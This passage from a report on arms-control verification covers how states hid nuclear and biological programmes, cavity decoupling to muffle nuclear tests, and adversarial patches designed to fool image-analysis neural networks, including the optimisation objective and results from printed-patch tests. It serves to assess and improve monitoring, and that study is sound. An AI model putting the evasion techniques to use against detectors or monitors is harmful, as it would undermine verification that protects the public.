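Syria also claimed that the site's pumps supplied a civilian water-treatment plant about five kilometres away, but it connected them to the plant only after the bombing. The IAEA could refute the claim because earlier images showed no connection. Archived images can expose a false account even when nobody understood them at the time.

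President Assad called the place "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said these came from Israeli missiles, but the IAEA thought this improbable given the particles' shape and distribution. Syria allowed no further visits, and the IAEA concluded only in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The agency complained that other states had not shared their information sooner and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

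### Iraq's hidden programmes and the error of 2003

Iraq, also a member of the NPT, concealed several methods of enriching uranium. Enrichment raises the proportion of the isotope uranium-235 until the material can be used in a bomb. The largest programme used electromagnetic separation, in which machines called calutrons charge uranium atoms and send them through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a tighter curve than the uranium-238 atoms and land in a separate collector. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and then dropped it as inefficient. Western analysts watching Iraq were mostly looking for centrifuges.

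Iraq's secret nuclear research began in the early 1980s at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors regularly checked declared nuclear fuel but did not enter the buildings that housed the secret work. According to David Kay, who led inspection teams in 1991, the main production plant at Tarmiya needed no security fence of its own because it lay inside a large military zone, and its electricity came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometres away. The plant therefore lacked two of the signs that an image analyst would look for. When the 1991 Gulf War began, the American target list contained two nuclear sites, but inspectors later identified more than twenty.

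After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to declare its banned weapons programmes to the United Nations, but it left out its uranium enrichment work. An Iraqi who had fled to American forces described the programme. Satellite images also showed Iraqis moving large metal discs, which specialists familiar with the Manhattan Project recognised as parts of calutron magnets. In late June 1991, Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of a military site while the equipment was removed. At another site a few days later, inspectors photographed trucks driving away with calutron parts as guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the programme in July, about nine years after starting it.

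Iraq then submitted a series of false declarations about its biological weapons. It presented al-Hakam, a plant built in 1988 to produce anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin, as an animal feed factory. Inspectors visited in 1991 and could not prove otherwise. They made more progress by asking foreign suppliers what Iraq had bought. Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria, than its hospitals could use, and it could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents. The following month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had also loaded the agents into weapons, and led inspectors to a huge store of documents kept at a chicken farm.

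This history made it easier to believe in weapons that no longer existed. In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining banned weapons and kept too few records to prove it. When American analysts saw gaps in Iraq's accounts and continued obstruction in 2002, they inferred that the weapons still existed.

They read satellite images in the same way. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council pictures of bunkers at Taji and pointed to a decontamination truck as a sign of chemical weapons. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, replied that movements at the site could just as easily have been routine. Trucks of that type also had ordinary uses, such as carrying water to fight fires. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team sent to find the weapons, found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme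 had ended in 1991.

A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reviewed the error in 2005. It found that some of the apparent rise in activity at suspected chemical sites may have come from satellites photographing them more often. Suppose a truck visits a depot on one day in ten. A satellite that photographs the depot on three random days a month will catch the truck about once every three months. If the satellite photographs the depot every day, it will catch the truck about three times a month, although nothing at the depot has changed. An automated monitor could make the same mistake if it counted suspicious events without allowing for the number of images.

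### Natanz, Fordow and Lavizan in Iran

Iran, another NPT member, built its first large enrichment plant near Natanz. Workers dug two huge halls, roofed them with concrete and buried them under several metres of earth. The plant had been under construction for about two years when an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, named the site at a press conference in Washington in August 2002. American intelligence may have known of it earlier. Within months of the press conference, independent analysts had published commercial satellite images that showed the halls before workers had finished covering them. Iran argued that its safeguards agreement didn't yet require it to declare the plant, because it had not brought in any nuclear material.

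Iran built a second plant, Fordow, in tunnels in a mountain near Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009. A few days earlier, Iran had sent the IAEA a brief letter about the plant, probably aware that the three countries knew of it. Iran said it had chosen the site in 2007, but the IAEA obtained commercial images that showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. American officials said they had watched the site for years before they were confident of its purpose, since a tunnel entrance looks much the same whatever is inside the mountain.

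Iran demolished an entire site at Lavizan, in Tehran. It had housed a military-linked research centre that the same opposition group named in 2003. Satellite images showed buildings there in August 2003 and bare ground by the following spring, but they did not show what Iran had done at the site. Iran said that it had cleared the land to return it to the city. IAEA inspectors took samples in June 2004 and found no nuclear material in the soil, but they warned that the clearance would have made any traces very hard to detect.

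The same limit applies to more recent pictures. In the days before American aircraft bombed Fordow on 22 June 2025, commercial satellites photographed a line of trucks near the tunnel entrances, and later images showed earth blocking some of the entrances. The trucks could have been removing equipment or bringing in earth. Images from the following months showed that tunnelling continued at a mountain just south of Natanz, and by early 2026 Iran had also buried the tunnel entrances at its Isfahan nuclear complex.

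Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. It thought that much of this was in the Isfahan tunnels. It could not check because Iran no longer let inspectors into the bombed sites and had already removed many of the agency's cameras in 2022. Satellite images can easily show fresh soil over a tunnel entrance, which suggests that nobody has driven in since, but they cannot show whether the uranium was inside when the entrance was closed.

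### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to belong to the civilian pharmaceutical and microbiological industry. Its institutes employed tens of thousands of people and did some genuine work on vaccines and medicines. Much of the equipment had a believable civilian purpose, because the fermenters that grow bacteria for a vaccine or a pesticide can also grow anthrax.

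In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. In the early 1990s an American and Russian team mapped where the victims had been at the time of the leak, and found that most had been in a narrow band downwind of the laboratory.

The accident raised suspicion about one military site but did not expose Biopreparat. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, exposed it when he defected to Britain in 1989, about 16 years after it was founded. When American and British officials visited several sites in 1991, Soviet staff still insisted that the work was defensive. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, went to the United States in 1992 and gave a much fuller account than Pasechnik had. President Yeltsin admitted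 that year that the country had continued an offensive programme.

### What image software could have caught

| Programme | How the state hid it | What exposed it | Time from start to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1998 tests | Night work, equipment back in place by day, few people informed | The explosions themselves | About 4 weeks from final approval |
| Syria, al-Kibar | False walls and roof, buried equipment | Photographs from inside | About 6 years |
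| Iraq, electromagnetic enrichment | Buried power supply, obsolete method | A defector, images of magnets, inspectors | About 9 years |
| Iraq, al-Hakam | Appearance of an animal-feed plant | Import records, then a defector | About 7 years |
| Iran, Natanz | Buried halls | An exile group, then satellite images | About 2 years |
| Iran, Fordow | Tunnels in a mountain | Foreign intelligence | About 3 years from the renewed work of 2006 |
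| Iran, Lavizan | Demolition and removal of soil | An exile group, then satellite images | Unclear |
| Soviet Union, Biopreparat | Civilian industry | Defectors | About 16 years |

These intervals are rough. For the Iranian sites they run to public disclosure, and governments may have known before then.

Software would probably have been most useful at Natanz and Lavizan. Excavating two enormous halls or razing a group of buildings changes the ground far more than season or shadow does, so change detection could have flagged either without information about the site's purpose. It might also have flagged the large building and river pipes at al-Kibar, if a satellite had taken good pictures during construction. But a monitor that flags every new building with a water supply would produce many false alarms. The leads from 2005 narrowed American analysts' search to one part of Syria, which made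 the building stand out.

Recognising what a site is for is harder. An object-detection model trained on known reactors would have relied on the features that Syria had removed or buried. Nothing in a model's training on centrifuge plants would have led it to flag Tarmiya. Someone had to remember a technology from the 1940s to identify the Iraqi magnets. A search for anything unusual might have picked out all these sites, but it might also have picked out the trucks at Taji.

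At Pokhran the software would have had plenty of images and a known site. It could have examined every picture, which the one regular analyst had no time to do. But India had designed its routine to make each morning's picture resemble the last, and years of digging had made fresh digging look normal. At best, the software would probably have alerted an analyst sooner. No picture could have shown whether the government had decided to test, since in 1995 the preparations had been real and no test followed.

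Image software would have helped least with Biopreparat and al-Hakam, where the buildings were in full view and the violation was what people did inside them. Human sources exposed Biopreparat, and import records were the first strong evidence against al-Hakam. A different kind of software might have helped with the records. It can compare a country's purchases of growth medium with the needs of its hospitals, if suppliers share their sales figures.

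### The cases nobody has found

All these programmes came to light, so they are a biased sample. Suppose five states hide their programmes carefully and five do so carelessly, and other states discover 10% of the careful programmes and 90% of the careless ones. On average, they would discover 0.5 careful programmes and 4.5 careless ones, so 90% of the known programmes would be careless, although only half of all the programmes were. The table's intervals have the same bias, because a programme that is still hidden has no date of exposure and cannot raise the average.

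South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before outsiders learned the extent of its programme. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons in 1993. Other governments had strongly suspected a weapons programme since the 1970s, when satellites photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert, but they did not know how many weapons South Africa had built. If de Klerk had said nothing, the case might still be in dispute.

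The sample probably also understates what satellites can do. It leaves out any programmes that satellites deterred, and a government that receives a private warning may stop early, as India perhaps did in 1995. Intelligence agencies have reason to keep such successes secret, while defectors often write books. The prominence of human sources in the known cases is therefore weak evidence of how often each method works, although the cases do show that several large programmes survived years of satellite photography.

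## How is treaty evasion studied before it happens?

A new treaty has no record of violations to learn from, and the records of older treaties omit undetected violations. Analysts therefore also invent violations and ask whether anyone would notice them, a method called evasion scenario analysis. They assume that the cheater is competent, well funded and familiar with the monitoring system. They list the ways the cheater might break the treaty and work out what each would cost and what physical traces it would leave. If this depends on something nobody has measured, an experiment may settle it. The analysts then ask whether the cheater would gain enough to justify the expense and the risk of exposure. Most of this work happens on paper, whereas in an adversarial exercise a team tries to fool a real monitor.

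Researchers have begun to apply the method to hidden computing, but they have used it to study nuclear testing for much longer. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but the body preparing for it, the CTBTO, already runs the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of seismic stations and other sensors.

### Exploding a bomb in a large cavity

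Brown and Bethe, in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, an early American paper, pointed out that testing underground, which avoids fallout, might also be the most effective way to conceal a test. But seismometers can record an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away. In 1959 Albert Latter and his colleagues at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, proposed weakening the seismic signal by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. A White House science panel reviewed several methods of concealment that March and thought this one the most promising, according to *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*.

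A bomb packed tightly into rock melts and crushes the rock around it, and this sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside. If the pressure on the wall stays low enough, the rock springs back without permanent damage and the waves are much weaker. Seismologists call this decoupling. The decoupling factor is the bomb's real yield divided by the yield that its seismic signal suggests, so a 700-ton explosion with a factor of 70 looks like a 10-ton one. (Yields are in tons of TNT, and a kiloton is 1,000 tons.)

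The pressure depends on how much energy each cubic metre of the cavity receives, so a bomb with twice the yield needs twice the volume. Latter, Martinelli and colleagues (1960), in *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions*, used a specification of 70 cubic metres per ton. For a spherical cavity of radius *r* metres and a yield of *W* tons:

4/3 × π × *r*³ = 70*W*, so *r* ≈ 2.56 × ∛*W*

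A 1-kiloton explosion needs a cavity with a radius of about 26 metres, and an 8-kiloton explosion needs one with a radius of about 51 metres. Doubling the radius increases the volume of rock to remove eightfold, from 70,000 to 560,000 cubic metres.

### What the experiments measured

The first calculations suggested that a cheater could greatly weaken the seismic waves from an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* gives a reduction factor of about 300, but this compares a cavity in salt with a packed explosion in tuff, a different rock. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities* reports a predicted factor of 132 for the Cowboy tests, in which both kinds of explosion were in salt. Researchers ran these tests in a Louisiana salt mine between December 1959 and March 1960, using conventional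 charges of 20 pounds to a ton, some in spherical cavities and some packed into the salt.

The Cowboy tests confirmed that cavities muffle explosions. They also seemed to show that the muffling would weaken only gradually as bombs became too large for their cavities. RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* concluded that a 20-kiloton test in a cavity no bigger than some that already existed might escape the detection network then under discussion in Geneva.

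The United States tested cavity decoupling with nuclear explosions in a salt dome in Mississippi. On 22 October 1964 it set off Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton bomb packed into the salt at a depth of 830 metres, according to *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* and later yield figures. Salmon left a cavity with a radius of about 17 metres, and on 3 December 1966 the United States exploded Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton bomb, inside it. After allowing for the difference in yield, seismologists found a decoupling factor of 72, give or take 8, compared with the 125 predicted just before the test. Sterling's signal was about as strong as that of a 5-ton charge packed into the salt.

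People have often cited Sterling as proof that a 70-kiloton test could pass for a 1-kiloton one. The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) calls this "doubly false" because nobody could fully decouple 70 kilotons, and the IMS would detect a 1-kiloton signal anyway.

A Soviet experiment at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan, suggests how much weaker the effect is at higher yields. A 64-kiloton explosion in 1971 registered magnitude 6.06 and left a cavity about 74 metres across. In 1976 the Soviet Union exploded 8 to 10 kilotons inside that cavity, which registered 4.06. Each unit of magnitude is a factor of ten in the signal, so the second signal was 100 times weaker, although the yield was only 6.4 to 8 times smaller. The cavity accounts for the remaining factor of about 12 to 15. Computer models adjusted to fit Sterling had given a factor of 50 to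 65.

By Latter's rule, the Azgir cavity was big enough for about 3 kilotons, so the bomb was roughly three times too large. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion. It took a nuclear experiment to show that the loss of muffling was much steeper than RAND had expected.

### One kiloton with and without a cavity

The National Research Council uses a formula that converts yield into seismic magnitude for a packed explosion in hard rock, in a geologically stable region:

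magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A 1-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A decoupling factor of 70 makes it look like an explosion of 1/70 of a kiloton and lowers the magnitude by 1.85, to 2.6. The reduction is smaller in hard rock, where small chemical explosions have achieved factors of only about 20 to 40.

| 1-kiloton explosion | Decoupling factor | Apparent yield | Magnitude |
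|---|---|---|---|
| Packed into rock | 1 | 1,000 tons | 4.45 |
| Cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 25–50 tons | 2.8–3.1 |
| Cavity in salt | 70 | 14 tons | 2.6 |

In geologically active regions, which absorb more of the signal, all these magnitudes are 0.4 lower.

For Asia, Europe and North Africa, the National Research Council estimated that the IMS had a 90% chance of detecting a magnitude 3.4 event and a 10% chance of detecting a magnitude 3.0 event. Stations within about 1,600 kilometres could detect smaller events, with a 90% chance at magnitude 2.8 and a 10% chance at 2.2. The packed explosion would be obvious. The IMS would probably miss the one in salt, but nearby stations might well detect it.

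Nearby stations also pick up higher frequencies, which a cavity muffles less. According to calculations that the National Research Council cites, the muffling factor for a 1-kiloton explosion drops from 70 to about 30 at 15 cycles per second and to 10 at about 25.

The cheater also reads detection figures differently from the monitor. A yield that a network detects 90% of the time gives him only a 10% chance of escape. To have a 90% chance, he must cut the yield to about a third. Weapon designers have usually wanted several tests, and at that lower yield his chance of escaping detection three times in a row is only about 73% (0.9³), assuming that the tests are independent.

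### Digging, leaks and the wrong yield

Garbin, in *Estimation of partial decoupling of cavity events*, considers it proven that cavities muffle explosions and sees the cost of mining them as the problem. The cheater also has to dig without attracting attention. Digging a cavity in hard rock for a 1-kiloton explosion would produce about 190,000 tonnes of waste, assuming the rock weighs 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre. Removing it would take more than 9,000 truckloads of 20 tonnes each. Satellites could photograph the trucks and the waste heap, and repeated synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images could reveal small movements of the ground above the cavity.

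Salt is easier to excavate. Engineers pump in fresh water and pump out brine, but they need about seven cubic metres of water for each cubic metre of salt, or roughly 490,000 cubic metres for this cavity. The cheater must also remove all the brine, because a liquid-filled cavity would transmit the shock, but an empty one may collapse. Air-filled cavities in salt are usually unstable below about 900 to 1,300 metres, while shallower ones have to be larger and may not contain the explosion. North Korea has no known salt deposits, and the Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani test sites lack thick enough layers.

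Russia could in principle reuse a cavity left by a Soviet explosion, but all eight that are large enough to fully decouple a one-kiloton explosion are in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan. Seismologists know where these cavities are, and earthquakes are so rare there that any tremor would look suspicious.

Decoupling also makes radioactive gas harder to contain. An ordinary underground explosion melts the surrounding rock, which helps seal it, but a decoupled explosion leaves existing cracks open, and xenon can escape through them. The IMS has sensors for such gases, and the National Research Council noted that in 2012 they could detect much lower concentrations than ten years earlier.

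Finally, the cheater may not know how large the explosion will be, since finding out is often a reason for testing a new design. Suppose he builds a cavity for 1 kiloton and the bomb yields 3. If the cavity performed like the one at Azgir, which reduced the signal by a factor of 12 to 15, the explosion would look like 200 to 250 tons instead of the planned 14. Its magnitude would be about 3.8, which the IMS would very probably detect. A cautious cheater would have to dig a larger cavity or test a smaller bomb, and either choice makes the scheme less attractive.

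### Hiding a test among mine blasts or in an earthquake

A cheater might instead let seismologists record the explosion and hope they mistake it for something else, such as a routine blast at a large mine. But miners fire their charges in a rapid sequence to break up the rock, and the blast may last tens of seconds. A nuclear explosion releases its energy almost at once, so it stands out. A 1993 study found that, to stay hidden, the nuclear explosion would have to be less than 10% of the size of the mine blast. On that basis, the National Research Council estimated that the largest routine blasts could hide a nuclear explosion of only about 20 to 60 tons. Seismologists also have recordings of hundreds of earlier blasts from such mines, which makes an unusual one easier to spot.

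Another proposal is to wait for a large earthquake and fire the bomb while the earthquake's waves are still shaking the seismometers. Nobody can predict earthquakes, so the cheater would have to leave a bomb in place, perhaps for years, and then decide very quickly that a suitable earthquake had begun. The National Research Council thought the attempt would fail anyway. An earthquake and a small explosion produce different frequencies, so filters can separate them. A seismic array, a group of linked instruments, can also tell waves apart by their direction and speed. The earthquake would mask the explosion least at stations close to the blast.

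On 5 October 1993, China exploded a nuclear device at its Lop Nur site, three days after a large earthquake in the same province had set off a series of aftershocks. *The Lop Nor nuclear explosion of 5 October 1993* (Fyen and Ringdal, 1993) used the coincidence to assess how well the site could be monitored. But the explosion had a magnitude of at least 5.65, so the case provides little evidence about whether an earthquake could hide a small one.

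Conversely, a monitor can mistake an earthquake for a nuclear test. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, studied a magnitude 4.8 event close to the Chinese test site. Its waves resembled those of earlier local earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests. Without those older recordings, a monitor might have raised a false alarm.

### Would the cheating be worth it?

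The US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in October 1999, after a debate that included concerns about decoupling. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) examined the technical objections and concluded that a state could not confidently hide an explosion of more than 1 or 2 kilotons from a fully working IMS, even with the best methods of evasion.

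The 2012 study's assessment of detection was somewhat more optimistic because there were more nearby stations. It found evasion credible only below a few kilotons worldwide, and up to a few hundred tons at well-monitored sites. To keep the chance of detection at or below 10% in Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America, a cheater would have to stay below 1 kiloton.

Both studies also covered what such small tests would achieve. Russia and China have the experience to hide a test, but according to the 2002 study, the results would add little to the threat they already posed. A state with little experience might learn more from a test but would be less able to predict how well its cavity would work. Some advanced weapons that American designers once considered would have needed several tests of more than a kiloton each, which the IMS would probably detect.

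Remote sensors can detect essentially no nuclear tests with yields below about a ton. The National Research Council accepted this and thought that such tests might help Russia maintain or modernise its arsenal, but it could not identify a significant advantage that a state would gain from them. The case for the treaty therefore depends on the judgement that undetectable violations don't matter much, which is harder to check than a decoupling factor.

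Well-informed defence experts still disagreed about this judgement, according to *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012), the published record of a Heritage Foundation event on the study. Better seismometers could not fully resolve such a dispute, because someone who thinks a few small tests would give Russia useful new battlefield weapons may find a threshold of several hundred tons unacceptable.

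### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret decoupled nuclear test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) describes the public evidence, a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometres away. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was very little possibility that it was anything but an explosion. China denied the accusation.

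The formula for stable regions converts magnitude 2.75 into about 20 tons. Lop Nur has no thick salt, so the decoupling factor for hard rock is more suitable, and it raises the estimate to between 400 and 800 tons. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, gave a similar range of hundreds of tons or perhaps a kiloton. These are estimates of how large a decoupled test would have been, not evidence that one took place.

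Dando told NPR that the ratio of different seismic waves was consistent with an explosion, but the signal was weak and came from only one station. He thought a natural event was still possible. The CTBTO said it had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart and could not determine their cause from those data. NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart* adds that the events were far below the level at which the network can confidently identify a nuclear explosion.

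In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched that day's recordings for events that routine processing might have missed. He used waveform cross-correlation, which slides the recording of a past event along new data and measures how closely they match at each moment. A new event from nearly the same place can produce a clear match even when noise hides it from an analyst. But the method depends on having a recording of a similar past event, and a first test in a new cavity might not resemble any earlier event.

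A machine-learning model usually needs many examples of what it is meant to recognise, but the National Research Council lists only three decoupled nuclear explosions, and the degree of decoupling is uncertain for one of them. Developers would have to train a model on simulations or chemical explosions, and could hardly check whether it worked on decoupled nuclear explosions.

### The objection to worst-case reasoning

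An analyst who assumes that a cheater is capable may end up also assuming that he is lucky. Suppose a hidden test requires the cheater to overcome six independent obstacles, and he has an 80% chance with each. An expert on any one obstacle would correctly say that he would probably overcome it, but his chance of overcoming all six is only about 26% (0.8⁶). RAND's claim about a 20-kiloton test had this weakness, since RAND assumed the cavity would perform well even when the bomb was too big for it. The explosion at Azgir was at most half as large and was easy to detect.

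Such scenarios can also make agreement harder. Hans Bethe, who explained decoupling to Soviet negotiators in Geneva in 1959, later wrote that doing so had embarrassed him because it implied that the Americans expected cheating on a massive scale. The two sides could not agree on inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal. Decoupling was only one of the reasons, but it gave an argument to those who wanted more inspections than the Soviet Union would accept. The National Research Council was surprised that people had cited decoupling for 50 years as a main obstacle to verification while the data on it remained so sparse. Before 1996, the United States had not thought the question important enough to pay for tests except at very small yields.

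Supporters of the method reply that scenarios help the monitoring side decide where to put its sensors. Work on decoupling drew attention to salt domes and to stations close enough to record high frequencies. The National Research Council recommended that the United States identify the areas best suited to decoupling, consider extra monitoring there and list the signs that a state was preparing to try it. The US Geological Survey's *Geologic Constraints on Cavity Decoupling* describes the agency's 40 years of support for such monitoring, including studies of the geology at foreign test sites.

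The strongest response to a proposed evasion scenario is to test it. On 30 September 2026, NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, announced that it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests. KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts* reports that the experiment also used radioactive tracers and was aimed at decoupled explosions. The experiment may add to the sparse data on decoupling, but chemical explosives pack much less energy into a given space than a nuclear bomb, and seismologists are still unsure how to convert results from one to the other.

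## Can painted patterns fool image analysis?

Researchers have tested coloured patterns far more often than most other ways of evading automated monitors. They design a pattern, put it on or near an object and check whether image-analysis software still finds the object. The stripes on Russian trucks and the tyres on Russian bombers seem to rely on looking unfamiliar. The designer of an adversarial patch instead calculates the pattern to fool a particular model. Such patches often work very well in digital tests, but printed ones have done less well, especially when the camera is far away.

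### Why small changes can mislead a network

A neural network turns the pixels of an image into a score, such as its confidence that the image shows a vehicle. In the simplest version, it multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed weight and adds the results. Someone who knows the weights can slightly darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score a little, and these reductions add up.

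Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.02. On a scale that many classifiers use, a drop from +1 to −1 lowers the model's confidence from 73% to 27%. A person might not notice the change, because no pixel has changed by more than 2% of the brightness range.

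Real networks have many layers, but they often behave roughly like a simple sum when the changes to an image are small. Training software already calculates how a network's errors depend on its weights. An attacker can use much the same calculation to find how the output depends on each pixel, and therefore which way to change that pixel.

In the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tried this on a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 8%, slightly worse than guessing. But their attack edited the image files, and an inspected state can't normally edit another country's satellite images. A state that had broken into the monitor's computers could do more damage in other ways. Without that access, it has to change what the satellite photographs.

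### How researchers design a patch

An adversarial patch alters only the part of the image that it covers, but it can alter that part as much as the designer likes. It also has to work in pictures that nobody has taken yet. Researchers therefore optimise it over many simulated views at once, by looking for the pattern *P* that minimises

E[ *s*( *A*(*x*, *P*, *t*) ) ]

Here *x* is an ordinary image of the object, and *t* is a random combination of viewing angle, light and scale. *A* is the image after software has pasted the pattern into it under those conditions, and *s* is the detector's confidence that the object is there. E is the average over many images and conditions. Designers usually add penalties for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and for abrupt colour changes that a camera would blur. The software typically starts from random colours, adjusts them to lower the average,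 and repeats this thousands of times.

A pattern with a low average score can still be detected from some directions. Suppose a detector reports any object that scores above 0.5. One pattern lowers the score to 0.1 from two directions but leaves it at 0.9 from a third, for an average of 0.37. Another lowers it to 0.4 from all three. The formula ranks the first pattern as better, although the detector catches it from the third direction and misses the second pattern from all three.

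Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) worked on hiding cars from the detectors in self-driving vehicles. In *R-PGA*, they changed the procedure to search for the conditions where the pattern worked worst and improve it there. They report that in physical tests this reduced the detector's average precision, an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, by 6.12% more than the best earlier method. The worst case matters even more to a state that has to hide a building for years, because one clear detection may be enough to start an investigation.

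### From altered pixels to printed patches

Early work altered whole images. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to notice could make a network misclassify a picture. In 2017, Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, a colourful sticker that could fool a classifier both in digital images and when photographed. A year later, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made a vision model label it a rifle. Other researchers extended patches to object detectors, which locate objects as well as identify them.

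Czaja and colleagues drew attention to the problem in remote sensing in 2018. Van Etten reports in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* that Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues used simulated patches in 2020 to hide aircraft from a detector. The effect weakened with distance. In 2022, Du and colleagues put printed patches on and around real cars and reported that they worked against an overhead detector. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article on threats to AI analysis of satellite images, cites both the aircraft study and the car study.

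Lian and colleagues later found that a patch in the background can suppress detection of a nearby object without touching it, according to *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026). Detectors use an object's surroundings as evidence, so a state might paint the ground beside a site instead of the site itself.

### What happened when researchers printed them

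Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote desert property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They put printed patches on the Jeep and on the ground along its route. They designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detection models they were attacking, an advantage a real evader would seldom have.

In digital tests, the patches reduced detection almost to zero. In the field, they had some effect at about 100 feet but none much above that, because the camera could no longer make out the pattern. Even at 100 feet, the software in the published examples mistook the Jeep for two objects instead of missing it, which would probably still have brought it to an analyst's attention.

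Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report better results against an older detector, YOLOv3. They compared a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof with strips on the ground around the car. In digital tests, the strips lowered the detector's confidence by an average of 85.5%, and the roof sheet lowered it by 72.6%.

In the physical tests, a camera about 40 metres up filmed cars in a side street, and a drone filmed others in a car park from about 60 metres. In the side street, the roof sheet worked better than the strips, reversing the earlier ranking. The sheet left 20% to 34% of the original confidence, while the strips left 43% in one test and 75% in another. Woo and Lee suggest that strips work only if they lie in the right place relative to the car, whereas a roof sheet moves with it. The car-park results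 were less consistent, and the roof sheet left 21%, 51% and 75% of the original confidence there.

These figures need some caution. Woo and Lee's table of physical results cites Du and colleagues, so the measurements may come from that earlier study. A fall in confidence also causes a missed detection only if the score drops below the alarm threshold. If a car's score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the system misses it at a threshold of 0.5 but still detects it at 0.2.

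In the digital tests, an ordinary obstruction caused most of the drop in the detector's performance. Its average precision was 56% on bare cars, 20% with a random pattern on the roof and 6% with the optimised one, so the random pattern accounted for about 36 of the 50 points lost. Woo and Lee give no figure for a printed random pattern, which leaves it unclear how much of the physical effect came from the design and how much from covering the roof with paper.

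Whether optimising patches with simulated weather makes them more effective depends on the measure. Woo and Lee found that patches optimised with simulated rain, fog and snow lowered the detector's confidence less than patches optimised without them, but reduced average precision more in all six comparisons. A monitor's operator would probably care more about which objects the software misses than about its average confidence.

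### What real inks can do

No printer can reproduce every colour on a screen, and researchers had assumed this would weaken a patch. Shrestha and colleagues tested the assumption in September 2026. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the printed colours were about 46% less vivid than specified. They then designed two kinds of two-metre decal for the tops of vehicles, one with the full range of screen colours and one with the colours their printer had produced.

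The researchers tested the decals in a simulated city, using 2,534 views of a box truck and two pickups from heights of 19 to 63 metres. Software had optimised the patterns using seven other vehicles. The tests covered four object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, and seven segmentation models, which label every pixel. For comparison, the researchers put an unoptimised decal of the same size on the same vehicles.

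Over three repetitions, restricting the colours strengthened the attack on three segmentation models and clearly weakened it on three other models, two of them detectors. The rest showed no clear difference. Shrestha and colleagues tried eleven more sets of colours and found that neither the number of colours nor their vividness explained the results. Three palettes matched in number and vividness but with different hues fooled the same model 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% of the time, and the researchers leave the reason open.

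The optimised patterns made the four detectors miss 3% to 7% of vehicles, but the unoptimised decal made them miss 1% to 5%. Optimisation never added more than 2.6 percentage points to the miss rate. A study that didn't test an unoptimised decal could have credited the whole effect to adversarial design.

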